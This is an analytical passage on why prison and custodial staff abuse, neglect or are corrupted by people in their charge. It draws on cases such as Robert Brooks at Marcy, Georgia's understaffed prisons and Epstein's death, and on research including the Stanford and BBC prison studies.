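### Tests of deference on arrival

The tests of obedience that Goffman and Scott described can turn violent. A prisoner who answers back in his first hour challenges an officer's standing in front of colleagues and other prisoners. The officer may feel that if he lets it pass, he will face the same challenge every day.

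James Marquart saw guards act on this belief at Eastham. In a 1986 article on physical coercion, he described beatings as an organised way to punish men who defied officers, for example by cursing them or refusing orders. Unofficial rules determined who deserved what punishment. Guards who were willing to fight earned their colleagues' respect and had better chances of promotion. Marquart observed this from the inside over many months, but only at one prison, which had an exceptionally violent regime.

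There are signs of something similar at Marcy. One prisoner told the Correctional Association of New York, which independently monitors the state's prisons, that staff had greeted him with a warning that this was a "hands on facility". The association asked the state in 2023 to investigate "rampant abuse" there, according to Truthout's *Officials Knew About Violence in Prison Where Robert Brooks Was Fatally Beaten*. Brooks's family maintained that he had done nothing to justify any force. The guards attacked him soon after he arrived, which would fit a test of this kind, but the timing can't show what they were thinking.

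### Loyalty among colleagues

An officer in trouble depends on his colleagues for help, so he has good reason to keep their trust. He can lose it by reporting one of them. In the 1980s, Kelsey Kauffman interviewed officers in Massachusetts and described the informal code they lived by. An officer must always go to the aid of another officer, a rule that protects lives. He must never inform on another officer or side with a prisoner against one, and these rules also protect officers who beat prisoners.

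New York's officers punished colleagues who broke such rules. They shunned officers who seemed soft on prisoners and called them "inmate lovers", as Chris Gelardi reported in *New York's Prisons Are Stuck in Their Brutal Past, Independent Review Finds* (2026). Nearly all the former officers from Marcy and Mid-State who spoke to the investigators acknowledged that "goon squads" beat prisoners they considered difficult. A new officer who objected would have been challenging an established practice in front of colleagues whose help he might need an hour later.

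Loyalty also helps officers escape punishment. Leonard Greene reports in *N.Y. prison system needs sweeping overhaul after inmate deaths, report says* that the investigators confirmed that officers, supervisors and medical staff falsified reports and blamed prisoners for their own injuries. Prosecutors alleged that after guards killed Nantwi, officers and sergeants mopped up the blood, planted a weapon and met at a diner to agree on a story. Such a cover-up requires several people, each of whom then has something to hide.

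Officers may also think their colleagues approve of harshness more than those colleagues really do. John Klofas and Hans Toch surveyed New York officers in the early 1980s and found that officers tended to overestimate their colleagues' hostility to prisoners. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Several men watching a beating may each dislike it but keep quiet because they assume the others approve. It is not known whether anyone in the infirmary at Marcy felt this way. Fisher and Walters could also have kept still out of indifference.

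### Dehumanisation

Dehumanising people means thinking of them as less than fully human, so that their pain seems to matter less. An experiment by Albert Bandura and two colleagues, published in 1975, tested whether this can make people harsher. Students supervised another group and punished its bad decisions with what they believed were electric shocks, choosing the strength each time. Some overheard an assistant describe the group as perceptive and understanding, some heard him call it an animalistic, rotten bunch, and others heard no description. Students gave the strongest shocks when he had insulted the group and the weakest when he had praised it. They also gave stronger shocks when they shared responsibility for the punishment with others.

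The experiment shows cause and effect more clearly than a prison can, but a student turning up a dial is far less violent than a guard strangling a man. In New York, the WilmerHale investigators described an "us versus them" mentality among officers and found that the mostly white officers treated Black prisoners worse. Brooks was Black, and Knott describes the guards who beat him as white. Race may have made it easier for them to hurt him, although no court had to decide whether it did.

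The philosopher Kate Manne and the psychologist Paul Bloom doubt that dehumanisation explains the worst cruelty. Both have argued that people who humiliate others often see them as fully human. A guard who wants a prisoner to feel ashamed has to assume that the prisoner can feel shame, and a guard who wants revenge has to think that the prisoner deserves it. This objection fits the tests of deference well, but it fits less well with an officer who hardly notices that a prisoner is in pain. Both kinds of officer could be in the same room.

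### Permissive leaders and weak discipline

Managers can encourage violence without ordering it. If a supervisor knows that certain officers beat prisoners and does nothing, the officers can reasonably conclude that he doesn't mind. Two months before Brooks died, officers at Marcy allegedly choked another prisoner in a place without fixed cameras, breaking his ribs and puncturing his lung. The federal judge in the family's lawsuit wrote that the state's corrections commissioner, Daniel Martuscello, had heard of those allegations and had received warnings about excessive force for years, WIBX reported in *NY Corrections Commissioner Remains Named in Wrongful Death Suit*. She kept him in the case but did not find him liable.

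The state's training academy was run on paramilitary lines, which the investigators thought could promote aggression. It taught recruits self-defence and departmental policy but not enough about how to talk to people who are unstable or traumatised, which left officers with fewer ways to end an argument without force.

Officers also had little reason to fear punishment. New York's prisoners filed nearly 1,200 complaints of excessive force in 2024, and the department substantiated 40 of them, about 3%. Some of the complaints were probably false, and others may have been true but impossible to prove.

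Poor investigations can also keep the number of proven complaints low, even when the complaints are true. New Jersey's Office of the State Comptroller, in *The Department of Corrections' Internal Affairs Unit Failed to Adequately Investigate Abuse* (2024), examined 46 files on alleged abuse at three prisons. In 22% of the cases, investigators had not interviewed all the eyewitnesses, and nearly 13% of the files lacked key evidence. The office blamed unclear procedures, inadequate training and a code of silence.

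Complaints of excessive force in New York fell by 42% between 2024 and 2025. Officers may have become more careful after seeing colleagues go to prison, which would support the view that weak discipline had encouraged violence. But in 2025 guards walked out for three weeks, the state dismissed more than 2,000 of them, and National Guard soldiers took over some of their duties. Complaints may also have fallen because prisoners had less contact with officers or less confidence in complaining.

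### The Stanford and BBC prison studies

Most of these causes concern the people around a guard or what he has learned to expect. Many people know a simpler explanation from the Stanford prison experiment, that almost anyone given a uniform and power over others will become cruel.

In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues chose the 24 male students who seemed most stable from about 75 applicants. They paid the students $15 a day and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in the basement of Stanford University's psychology department. Prisoners wore smocks, numbers and ankle chains. Guards had khaki uniforms, mirrored sunglasses and batons, but Zimbardo forbade them to hit anyone. He acted as prison superintendent and made an undergraduate, David Jaffe, the warden.

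The prisoners rebelled on the second day. Guards drove them back with fire extinguishers, stripped them and took away their beds. Over the next days they woke prisoners at night to be counted, made them do press-ups and humiliated them sexually. Five prisoners left early, most of them in severe distress, and Zimbardo stopped the study after six days instead of the planned two weeks. About a third of the guards were inventively cruel. Others were strict but stayed within the rules, and a few did prisoners small favours. In their 1973 paper, Craig Haney, Curtis Banks and Zimbardo concluded that the situation had produced the cruelty, since they had assigned normal young men to the roles at random. Zimbardo later made the same argument when he testified in defence of an American soldier who had abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq.

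Later research weakened this conclusion. The French researcher Thibault Le Texier went through the experiment's archives and interviewed 15 participants for a paper published in 2019. He found that the experimenters had given the guards a good deal of direction, including a timetable and ideas for making prisoners uncomfortable. Some of these came from a mock prison that Jaffe had run in a student residence. The guards also did not realise they were subjects of the study, and thought their job was to help the experimenters get results from the prisoners.

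Alexander Haslam, Stephen Reicher and Jay Van Bavel analysed a recording in which Jaffe urges a guard who had been hanging back to be tougher. Jaffe tells him that every guard has to be tough for the study to work, and that the results will help to reform real prisons. They argue that people become cruel when leaders persuade them that cruelty serves a worthy cause they share. Zimbardo and Haney replied that encouraging guards to be tough was very different from telling them to invent humiliations. The coaching does not explain everything the cruellest guards did, but because of it the study cannot show what guards do when nobody encourages them.

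The volunteers may have been unusual as well. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed newspaper advertisements for "a psychological study of prison life" and for "a psychological study". People who answered the prison advertisement scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism and narcissism, and lower on empathy, than those who answered the other. Random assignment made the guards and prisoners similar to each other, but it could not make them representative of people in general.

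In December 2001, Reicher and Haslam ran a prison study in England, which the BBC filmed and broadcast. They randomly assigned five men to be guards and ten to be prisoners. The guards had better food and rooms, controlled the keys, and could reward or punish. Unlike Zimbardo, the researchers took no part in running the prison and did not tell the guards how to behave.

The guards were uneasy about their power and disagreed over how to use it, and several did not want to seem authoritarian. At first prisoners could hope to be promoted to guard, but after one promotion the researchers announced there would be no more. The prisoners then began to act together, which the guards never did. On the sixth day some prisoners broke out of their cell and the guards' regime collapsed. Guards and prisoners agreed to live as an equal commune, which soon struggled because some members would not follow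 its rules. A group of them planned to take over as a new and much harsher set of guards, but the researchers ended the study on the eighth day, before they could do so.

Together, the studies are evidence against the idea that being a guard is enough to make people cruel, since the BBC's guards hardly used their authority. The studies do not show that leadership made the difference, because they differed in other ways too. The British guards knew that millions of people might watch them on television, they were outnumbered two to one, and some may have heard of the earlier experiment. Since the guards in each study influenced one another, each study is closer to one observation than to a sample of individuals. We cannot learn from either study how often real officers abuse prisoners, or what happens when they do the job for twenty years and sometimes get hurt. The evidence from New York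 and Texas is messier, but it comes from real guards, and it also suggests that leaders and colleagues play an important part.

### The human traits behind the abuse

Most of these causes depend on feelings and social needs. A guard who takes revenge has to be angry and often believe the prisoner deserves it. One who beats a man for insolence has to care what the man thinks of him. An officer who lies for a colleague usually wants to keep that colleague's friendship or protection. Sexual abuse generally requires sexual desire, and some abusers also enjoy power over a particular person.

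Guards can also use force only as a means to an end. An officer who pulls apart two fighting men may have nothing against either of them, and he stops when they stop. Someone who wants only the result has no reason to continue once he has achieved it or an easier method is available, so whether he continues is a useful test of his motive. Brooks was in handcuffs and surrounded by guards, so they did not need 16 minutes of violence to control him.

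The same act can come from emotion or calculation, though. An officer may hit a new arrival because his pride is hurt, or because he expects a frightened prisoner to be less trouble later. He may threaten retaliation out of anger, or because he has judged that it will deter others. At Eastham the beatings helped the guards' standing among their colleagues and also kept the prison under control, so guards without pride would still have had a reason to beat prisoners.

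Force used without anger is not necessarily milder. In five experiments published in 2017, Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham found that people were more willing to hurt a victim for gain, such as money, if they saw the victim as less than human. Dehumanisation made no such difference when they wanted to punish someone for doing wrong, since punishment makes sense only if the person can understand and suffer for what he did. The shocks in Bandura's experiment fit this pattern, because their supposed purpose was to improve the other group's decisions. Most participants in the 2017 experiments judged imagined cases, so the results concern what people say they would be willing to do.

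## How people in custody come to be neglected

Custodians can also kill people through neglect. In February 2023 staff at Calhoun State Prison in Georgia found a man dead in his cell, leaning against the door and wrapped in the padding of his mattress. He had died of dehydration and kidney failure, and nobody had entered the cell for two days. Other prisoners said he had thrown water through the flap in his door, and that staff responded by closing the flap, cutting off his water and no longer bringing him meals. The coroner had to wait at the prison gate because nobody was there to open it. He thought the man had been dead for seven or eight hours before staff found him.

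The case comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Investigation of Georgia Prisons* (2024). If the prisoners were right, it began with a deliberate punishment, but the man died because nobody came back to check on him. Neglect of this kind commonly happens because there are too few staff, or because staff don't believe complaints, are tired or used to what they see, or each leave the problem to someone else. Several of these causes can contribute to the same death.

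### Too few staff in Georgia

Georgia holds almost 50,000 people in 38 prisons. Investigators visited 17 of them in 2022 and 2023 and found about half of all officer posts empty. The average vacancy rate rose from 49.3% in 2021 to 56.3% in 2022, then fell to 52.5% in 2023. In December 2023 the rate was above 70% at ten prisons. At one large men's prison, a single officer was often in charge of two buildings with nearly 400 beds. The officer was supposed to switch buildings every 30 minutes, so one building was always without an officer.

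When someone stabbed a man at Ware State Prison in May 2022, no officers were in the dormitory. Other prisoners beat on a window to get attention, but no one came for half an hour. At another prison, three men wheeled a badly cut prisoner to the medical unit on a cart in the middle of the night. They had apparently left through a fire exit and cut a hole in a fence. The head of one ambulance service estimated that crews waited an average of 30 minutes for staff to open the gates.

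Gangs took over much of the work officers no longer did. They decided where people slept, who ate, who showered and who got a job. The building tenders at Eastham had held similar power, but staff chose them and could remove them, while Georgia's gangs answered to their own leaders. Between November 2021 and August 2023, the state recovered 27,425 weapons from its prisons.

Georgia recorded 48 homicides in its prisons from 2018 to 2020 and 94 from 2021 to 2023. The 35 in 2023 amount to roughly 70 per 100,000 prisoners. Understaffing can't be the whole explanation, since homicides reached a record in 2023 even though the state hired slightly more officers than it lost that year. Many cell locks were broken, and the prisons often failed to keep rival gangs apart. But the lack of staff clearly mattered in some cases. In 2022 prisoners killed a handcuffed man while the only officer on duty was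 running the control centre and supervising both sides of the building.

No court has tested the Justice Department's findings. Georgia replied that its prisons exceeded the Constitution's requirements, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Justice Department finds Georgia is ‘deliberately indifferent’ to unchecked abuses*. But the investigators probably saw the prisons at their best, because the state made them arrange visits weeks or months ahead and often brought in dozens of extra officers for the day.

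Georgia has since committed more than $600 million in new spending and says staff turnover fell to 28% by the 2025 financial year. In December 2025 the corrections commissioner told lawmakers the prisons were still 1,000 guards short. The state counted 66 homicides in its prisons in 2024, nearly twice the 2023 figure. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution identified 62 for 2024. These numbers are now harder for outsiders to check because the state stopped including the manner of death in its monthly reports in March 2024.

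In January 2026 a fight at Washington State Prison killed four prisoners. Authorities charged 12 others with murder, according to the Associated Press' *Prisoners charged with murder and other crimes in deadly fight* (2026). The previous July, 72% of the prison's staff positions had been vacant. Conditions at Valdosta State Prison may be worse. *Men live amid darkness, raw sewage at South Georgia prison, group says* (Ryan, Sutcavage and McCollum, 2026) reports claims by the Southern Center for Human Rights, a legal organisation that advocates for prisoners. The center says that 73% of officer posts there were vacant in May, that two officers worked one shift in a prison for about 1,000 men, and that 25 people died between January 2025 and August 2026. One was a 21-year-old who was strangled and whose body was not found for two days. The state is reviewing the allegations. It has set aside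 $107 million for repairs at Valdosta since the 2021 financial year and spent about $3.2 million of it.

### Staff who are there but do little

Hiring more officers doesn't help much if they stay in the office. Crewe, Liebling and Hulley (2014), in *Heavy–light, absent–present*, developed their two scales to explain why some prisons with friendly staff were unpleasant to live in. They drew on the comparison of seven English prisons, for which researchers surveyed 1,145 prisoners and 500 staff and interviewed 247 people. Combining the scales gives four kinds of prison:

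| | Staff authority absent | Staff authority present |
|---|---|---|
| **Heavy** | Some high-security prisons, where restrictions are tight and officers have retreated from the landings | The two public prisons in the study |
| **Light** | The five private prisons in the study, to very different degrees | A few small, well-staffed units, such as two that Scotland ran from the 1970s to the 1990s |

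Prisoners found too much authority unpleasant. Those in the public prisons called some officers bullying, and one said he knew exactly where he stood with staff: "On the bottom of their shoe." In one public prison, none of the uniformed staff surveyed agreed that most prisoners are decent people, compared with 19% in a similar private one.

Yet prisoners in three of the five private prisons rated their lives consistently worse than prisoners in comparable public ones. Prisoners in the private ones described officers who ran off the wing when the alarm sounded, and one who said "please stop" while men beat someone on the floor. The rules were so vague that people got into trouble without knowing why, and those who wanted to avoid drugs found it harder because nobody policed the dealers. One man said he could do what he liked as long as he didn't need the officers' help. Prisoners in the public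 prisons were often more relaxed, because they expected an officer to step in if somebody attacked them.

Prisoners tended to see the kind of leniency described in earlier sections as skilful if they believed the officer could have acted. If the officer was afraid of them, they saw it as avoidance, or what Liebling and Price call an "omission of duty". A minority, though, liked weakly supervised wings because they could deal drugs or exploit others there. Paramilitary prisoners in Northern Ireland in the 1970s and 1980s didn't want officers to police them either, partly because they had little to fear from one another.

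### Disbelief

Prisoners sometimes lie to staff, so officers learn to discount what prisoners tell them. Suppose one in twenty complaints of chest pain comes from a man having a heart attack. An officer who dismisses every complaint will be right nineteen times out of twenty, and his experience will seem to support his judgement until a prisoner dies.

Investigators can disbelieve a complaint even when the accused man confirms much of it. In May 2022, a gay man in custody in Georgia reported that his cellmate had wounded him with a homemade blade, tied him up and raped him. He said the cellmate's gang had told the cellmate to get him out of the cell because he was gay. The cellmate told investigators that the man had been tied up, that they had had sex and that a gang had ordered him to drive the man out. The investigators still classed the complaint as unsubstantiated, a label that can simply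 mean the evidence fell short, and the U.S. Department of Justice found no sign that they did anything more.

Disbelieving people in custody is especially dangerous when they are ill, although a doctor who believes a patient can still misdiagnose him. Medical experts reviewed 52 deaths in US immigration detention between 2017 and 2021 for *Deadly Failures* (2024), a report by the American Civil Liberties Union and two other organisations. The experts judged that proper care would or might have prevented 95% of the deaths, and found wrong or incomplete diagnoses in 88%. They knew how each case had ended, which can make warning signs look more obvious than they were at the time. The three organisations campaign against the detention system.

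Deaths have risen since. The Guardian counted 32 deaths in Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) custody in 2025, the most in about two decades. The count covers all causes, and the number of people in detention also grew by more than half that year, so the rise doesn't show that care got worse. But more deaths mean more families waiting for an explanation, and a full medical review usually takes years.

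### Exhaustion and habit

Prisons short of officers ask the remaining ones to work longer. In Virginia, 29% of officer posts were vacant in July 2026, and the state spends millions of dollars a year on overtime, according to WVTF's *Even during an industry-wide staffing shortage, this Virginia prison logged dozens* (2026). Officers on duty may be too tired to notice what is happening around them.

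The financier Jeffrey Epstein killed himself in a federal jail in Manhattan in August 2019, while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. That night, two officers working overtime sat a few metres from his cell, and prosecutors said that for about two hours they appeared to be asleep. They skipped the required counts and rounds, then signed forms stating that they had done them. Fatigue doesn't explain all of the neglect, since they also spent part of the night browsing the internet.

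Habit can lead even alert staff to neglect people in custody. An officer who has looked into a hundred quiet cells expects the next one to be quiet too, and may start filling in the log without looking. In 2023, Georgia's own auditors checked 13 prisons and found that 12 had failed to properly document the 30-minute checks in their segregation units. Some staff had apparently recorded checks before or after they were due. People can also get used to violence. *Georgia prison fight kills 3 inmates and injures over a dozen* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes Atteeyah Hollie of the Southern Center for Human Rights, who described "a state of normalized crisis" after the fight at Washington State Prison.

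### Leaving it to someone else

Epstein was also alone in his cell that night, although the jail's psychologists had emailed more than 70 staff to say that he needed a cellmate. When his cellmate left the day before he died, nobody arranged a replacement. Each person who read the email could assume that someone else would do it.

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested this tendency in 1968. Students talking over an intercom from separate rooms heard a recording that they took for another participant having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the victim's speech ended. The figure was 62% when they thought one other person was listening and 31% when they thought there were four. Prison officers have assigned duties and training, so the percentages won't carry over to a prison, but an officer who receives a message sent to 70 colleagues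 is in much the same position as a student who thought others were listening.

Officials can also divide up the work so that nobody has the job of noticing. At several Georgia prisons, cameras filmed the housing units, but no one watched the footage live. Wardens could generally view it, but shift supervisors could not. The officers who watched Robert Brooks die may each have waited for another to step in, but they also had reason to fear their colleagues' anger if they intervened.

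### Neglect in care homes

Most research on neglect outside prisons concerns old people. In 2019 Yongjie Yon and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, on abuse in care homes and similar institutions. Only nine studies met their criteria. Some had asked residents what had happened to them in the past year, and others had asked staff what they had done:

| | Residents who reported it | Staff who admitted it |
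|---|---|---|
| Psychological abuse | 33.4% | 32.5% |
| Physical abuse | 14.1% | 9.3% |
| Financial abuse | 13.8% | too few studies |
| Neglect | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Sexual abuse | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Overall, 64.2% of staff admitted to some form of abuse. The two columns measure different things, although they look similar, because one careless night worker can neglect thirty residents.

Both kinds of report probably miss a good deal. Residents with severe dementia often can't answer a survey, and others are afraid to criticise the people who wash them. Neglect is especially hard to report because a resident may not know that someone should have turned her during the night, and a carer who forgot to do it may not realise it. Australia's royal commission on aged care gave a higher estimate in 2020, finding that 30.8% of residents had experienced neglect. Much of the gap could be due to researchers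 defining neglect differently.

### Neglect and indifference

The officers in Manhattan falsified their forms because they knew they should have made the rounds. Their failure was neglect because they recognised their duty and didn't carry it out. Indifference here means that a custodian recognises no duty at all. A builder who drains a pond, for example, hasn't neglected the frogs in it, because he never thought he owed them anything.

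American law uses the word "indifference" differently. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a prison official shows "deliberate indifference" if he knows of a substantial risk of serious harm to prisoners and disregards it. The Justice Department accused Georgia of this. But Georgia accepts that it must keep prisoners safe and denies that it has failed, so in the terms used here the charge is one of neglect. The distinction matters because an auditor, a lawyer or a grieving mother can remind officials of a duty they accept, and may embarrass them into acting. Such reminders achieve nothing with someone who doesn't recognise the duty, although he may have other reasons to keep his captives alive. Neglect can turn into indifference, since an officer who ignores enough calls for help may eventually stop thinking that he ought to answer them.

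Every route to neglect except indifference depends on some limitation. Staff shortages matter because an officer can be in only one place at a time and a second one costs money. Any kind of custodian can be scarce, but taxpayers' reluctance to spend money on prisoners is peculiar to humans. Officers disbelieve complaints because they can't easily check them or are too suspicious to try. They overlook things through exhaustion and habit because they need sleep and their attention fades when nothing changes. Custodians leave a problem to others only when there are several of them, they don't know what the rest will do, and each would prefer to avoid the trouble. An indifferent custodian could be tireless, well informed and present in every cell, and still let a man die of thirst because it saw no reason to bring him water.

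## How staff are corrupted, and whom it helps

A custodian who sees no other reason to bring a prisoner water may still do it for money. In Nazi and Soviet camps, bribes sometimes kept prisoners alive. In ordinary prisons today, bribes mostly pay for phones and drugs, and the trade harms many prisoners who don't profit from it. Some officers enter the trade without planning to make money, after breaking a small rule for a prisoner they like.

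### From a shared lunch to blackmail

Suppose an officer shares his lunch with a hungry prisoner, which the prison forbids. Over the next few weeks they talk about football and the officer's divorce. Then the prisoner asks him to post a letter without sending it through the mailroom. When the officer hesitates, the prisoner mentions the lunch. The officer posts the letter, which is a worse offence, so the prisoner has a stronger threat to make when he asks for a phone.

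Each step can look sensible to the officer at the time. In this invented example, a manager who learned of the lunch would give him a warning, which counts as a loss of 1. Posting the letter would mean a loss of 5 if anyone found out, but the chance of that is only one in ten, so he prefers an expected loss of 0.5 to a certain loss of 1. The prisoner can now expose both offences, for a total loss of 6. Smuggling a phone could send the officer to prison, a loss of 50, but with the same one-in-ten chance the expected loss is 5, still less than 6. He has gone from facing a warning to committing a serious crime in two steps, and the prisoner can now threaten him with a loss of 56.

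Each favour the officer does to buy silence gives the prisoner more to reveal. He would do better to own up about the lunch. But if his managers would sack him for it, even the first threat is strong, so a prison that punishes every small breach severely may make its staff easier to blackmail. *Surge in prison officers investigated over inappropriate relationships with inmates* (Martin, 2025) quotes Bronwen Frow-Jones of Cardiff University, who thinks officers need to feel safe reporting problems. She also says that the prisoners with the most influence over dealing tend to get on best with staff. These prisoners have all day to notice which officers look exhausted or short of money, and a friendly chat can help an officer keep the peace and also help a dealer choose whom to approach.

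Nobody knows how many officers follow this path. Researchers usually learn of it from people who got caught, so their cases don't include an officer who shared his lunch once and stopped there. Other officers may give in to violence or intimidation without any friendship. There is little research on the subject. An American doctoral thesis from 1981 was long the only empirical study devoted to corruption among prison staff, and many later studies of staff who became too close to prisoners used the same data from Texas.

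Those studies link wrongdoing to low pay, stress, poor supervision and a lack of support from managers, colleagues or family. But wrongdoing could also cause stress, since an officer whom a prisoner is blackmailing will probably find his job stressful.

### Too much control and too much care

In Hamilton's boundary seesaw model (2010), excessive kindness and excessive harshness are two ways of losing the right distance from a captive. Hamilton developed the model in a secure psychiatric setting, where staff feel pulled towards becoming either a "security guard" or a "super-carer" (Lorentz, 2023, *Adapting the boundary seesaw model (Hamilton, 2010), to supervise Clinical Nurse Specialists*).

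The seesaw has control at one end and care at the other. A staff member near the middle negotiates with the people in her charge, and can listen to them while keeping to the rules. Using a nickname or relaxing a rule moves her slightly away from the middle. Singling out one person for special care or punishment is a more serious boundary crossing. Violations, such as smuggling, abuse or a sexual relationship, lie at the ends. The guards who beat Robert Brooks would be at the control end, and an officer who falls in love with a prisoner would be at the care end.

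The model explains how a kind officer can get into serious trouble while staying kind. It is less useful for explaining an officer who smuggles purely for money and doesn't care about the prisoners. It also makes care and control look like opposites, although prisoners in the English comparison of public and private prisons often felt safer with officers who kept firm control.

An affectionate sexual relationship between an officer and a prisoner can look consensual. Tracey Boateng, an officer at Pentonville prison in London, received a suspended sentence in 2025 after a camera recorded her kissing and hugging a drug dealer during a relationship described in court as a "fairytale". It can be hard to tell who is exploiting whom. The officer has so much power that the prisoner may not feel free to refuse her, but he can end her career by telling someone, and her affection gives him a way to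 ask for favours. Other staff can suffer too. After a video of an officer having sex with a prisoner at Wandsworth spread online, other women working there faced sexual approaches from people who saw them as "fair game".

### Counting corrupt staff in England and Wales

In 2006 the press obtained the findings of a Metropolitan Police report, which estimated that at least 1,000 prison staff in England and Wales were corrupt and that more than 500 had inappropriate relationships with prisoners. That estimate is now 20 years old. Current official figures are much lower because they count cases that came to light rather than estimate the total.

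HMPPS's *HM Prison and Probation Service annual staff equalities report* (2025) counts 1,344 misconduct cases in the year to March 2025, of which about 30% ended in dismissal. Inside Time's *More prison staff appear in court as 1,000 staff have been disciplined* puts the number dismissed at 405, up from 287 the year before. In the Ministry of Justice's *Prison Officers* (2026), a minister gave Parliament separate figures for relationships with prisoners. The Ministry of Justice has also published convictions over such relationships, and the number of Ministry of Justice cases in which officers brought in drugs:

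| | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Prison and probation staff dismissed for any misconduct | 287 (2023/24) | 405 (2024/25) |
| Officers investigated over a relationship | 40 (2019/20) | 42 (2024/25) |
| Officers penalised over a relationship | 12 (2019/20) | 23 (2024/25) |
| Officers convicted over a relationship | 0 (2020) | 15 (2025) |
| Cases of officers bringing in drugs | 10 (2019) | 21 (2023) |

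The dismissal figures include staff who did nothing corrupt and exclude privately run prisons. The ministry counts any relationship that compromises an officer's ability to do the job, whether or not it is sexual. Women were 31 of the 42 officers investigated over relationships in 2024/25, but only about 31% of all officers. Much of that difference may be because most prisoners are men. Across all types of misconduct, male staff were more than twice as likely as female staff to face a case.

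Martin obtained much higher figures through a freedom of information request, in which investigations over relationships rose from 51 in 2020 to 144 in 2024. The two sets of figures probably differ because investigations were counted differently. The prison service set up a specialist counter-corruption unit in 2019, so more convictions could also mean that the authorities are catching more people. HM Inspectorate of Prisons finds the scale of staff corruption hard to determine, and thinks inexperienced staff increase the risk. Almost 40% of officers have been in the job for less than three years.

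### A market in phones and drugs

Corruption depends on opportunities and on incentives to use them, according to *Keeping an Eye on the Keeper* (1984). Staff have opportunities to smuggle because they leave the prison and return every working day. They can also sell better jobs, early release or warnings of searches. Kerri Pegg, who governed Kirkham prison in Lancashire, approved temporary release for a drug dealer she was in a relationship with and accepted a £12,000 Mercedes from him. A court jailed her for nine years in 2025.

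Prisoners may have little cash, but relatives and criminal associates outside can pay on their behalf. SEROCU, a regional police unit, investigated a case in which a prisoner's partner let him use her bank account for payments connected with smuggling. The police also found messages between him and a serving prison officer about bringing 16 phones into High Down prison in Surrey.

Banning phones in prison makes them expensive because whoever brings them in wants payment for the risk. Suppose an officer values his job and liberty at £100,000 and thinks he has a 1% chance of getting caught on each trip. He needs at least £1,000 to make a trip worthwhile, or about £63 per phone if he carries 16. If better searches double his chance of getting caught, he needs £2,000. Some officers will then decide against smuggling. But if prisoners will pay the higher price, anyone still willing to take the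 risk can earn more than before.

Vice reported that a tiny phone costing £25 outside sold for up to £500 in British prisons. In Mauritius, witnesses told a commission of inquiry that people had offered them 10,000 to 100,000 rupees to smuggle in one smartphone, according to *Extract from report on drug trafficking* (2023). For some, that was almost five months' pay.

Contraband enters prisons through staff, visitors, post, drones and packages thrown over the wall, and criminals tend to switch routes when the authorities close one. MPs on the Justice Committee found in *Tackling the drugs crisis in our prisons* (2025) that tighter physical security can lead gangs to corrupt staff instead. In 2006 Crewe concluded from his research on prison drug dealing that corrupt staff could bring in the largest quantities. In the US Sentencing Commission's *2025 Prison Contraband Offenses* (2025), prison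 employees account for only 3.2% of the 852 people sentenced under the federal contraband guideline between the 2019 and 2023 financial years, while prisoners account for 87.4%. Staff may still bring in a lot, because one officer can supply many of the prisoners who are later caught.

### Who gains and who gets hurt

Many prisoners use smuggled phones to talk to their children. *The demand for and use of illicit phones in prison* (Ellison, Coates and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with 67 prisoners and 20 heads of security across 20 prisons in 2014. The heads of security believed crime drove most of the demand. Prisoners agreed that dealers relied on phones, but many wanted one mainly because official phones were expensive, lacked privacy and were often unavailable when their families were at home. Some prisoners thought illegal phones reduced violence, since people argued less over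 the official ones and felt less cut off.

Phones are cheap and legal outside, so a prison can compete with smugglers by providing its own. In prisons that had put phones in cells, prisoners and heads of security thought there were fewer illegal ones on wings for the best-behaved prisoners. Those prisoners might have been less likely to buy illegal phones anyway. A prison can't supply the drugs that dealers sell, but treatment and more time out of cells might reduce demand.

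The same trade puts weaker prisoners in danger. Powerful prisoners make them look after phones, so that the weaker man takes the punishment if officers find one. Drugs can sell for up to 100 times their street value, and a prison governor told the Justice Committee that debts could reach £10,000. One former prisoner described "Black Eye Friday", when men who couldn't pay on payday were beaten. Others have to hide weapons or attack staff to work off their debts, and dealers may demand money or sex from debtors' families.

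Kyle Batsford died at Lindholme prison in South Yorkshire in 2019. An investigation found that other prisoners had bullied him into testing the strength of Spice, a synthetic drug, because he was in debt. Nothing suggests that an officer supplied it. But a corrupt officer who brings in a package rarely sees what happens to prisoners who can't pay for it, and he may go on thinking of bringing it in as a harmless favour.

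### Bribes that kept people alive

When an institution intends to kill people or work them to death, a guard who breaks its rules for money may save a life. *Remembering Survival* (2010), the historian Christopher Browning's study of the factory camps at Starachowice in occupied Poland, draws on the testimony of 292 survivors. In 1942 Jews in the nearby Wierzbnik ghetto paid for work cards that might get them into these camps. On 27 October the Germans emptied the ghetto, sending nearly 4,000 people to their deaths at Treblinka and about 1,600 to forced labour. A bribe that secured a card bought a place as a slave labourer and a chance of survival.

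A camp guard could take whatever a prisoner had on him, but not valuables the guard didn't know about. Some local Jews had left property with Polish neighbours and could draw on it later, while prisoners who arrived from the Majdanek camp had almost nothing to trade.

An outsider could offer even more, because he could keep paying for as long as the prisoners stayed alive. The German industrialist Oskar Schindler gave money, drink and luxuries to Amon Göth, the commandant of the Płaszów camp near Kraków, and to other officials. The bribes helped him keep Jewish workers at his factory and later move many of them away from the killing. About 1,200 people survived under his protection. Göth remained a murderer, but his greed gave Schindler a way to influence him. The historian David Crowe also records accusations that Marcel Goldberg, a prisoner clerk who helped draw up the list of workers,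 sold places on it for diamonds, so that prisoners who had none could lose their places.

A bribe could also pass the danger to other prisoners. In *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich* (1962), Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's novel about a Soviet labour camp, a gang's foreman takes pork fat to the people who assign the work, to keep his men off a bare, freezing building site. Somebody still has to work there, so another gang with less to offer will be sent instead. A novel can't show how often this happened, but Solzhenitsyn based this one on his own years in the camps.

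### Wanting something for oneself

A guard who ignores smoking in return for a quiet wing gets help with his job, whereas a bribed guard gets something for himself. Bribery can therefore work even when the guard's employer wants the prisoners dead. It requires a guard with private wants, such as money, sex or a better car, that the captives or people outside can satisfy. He must also have something to sell and enough freedom from supervision to deliver it.

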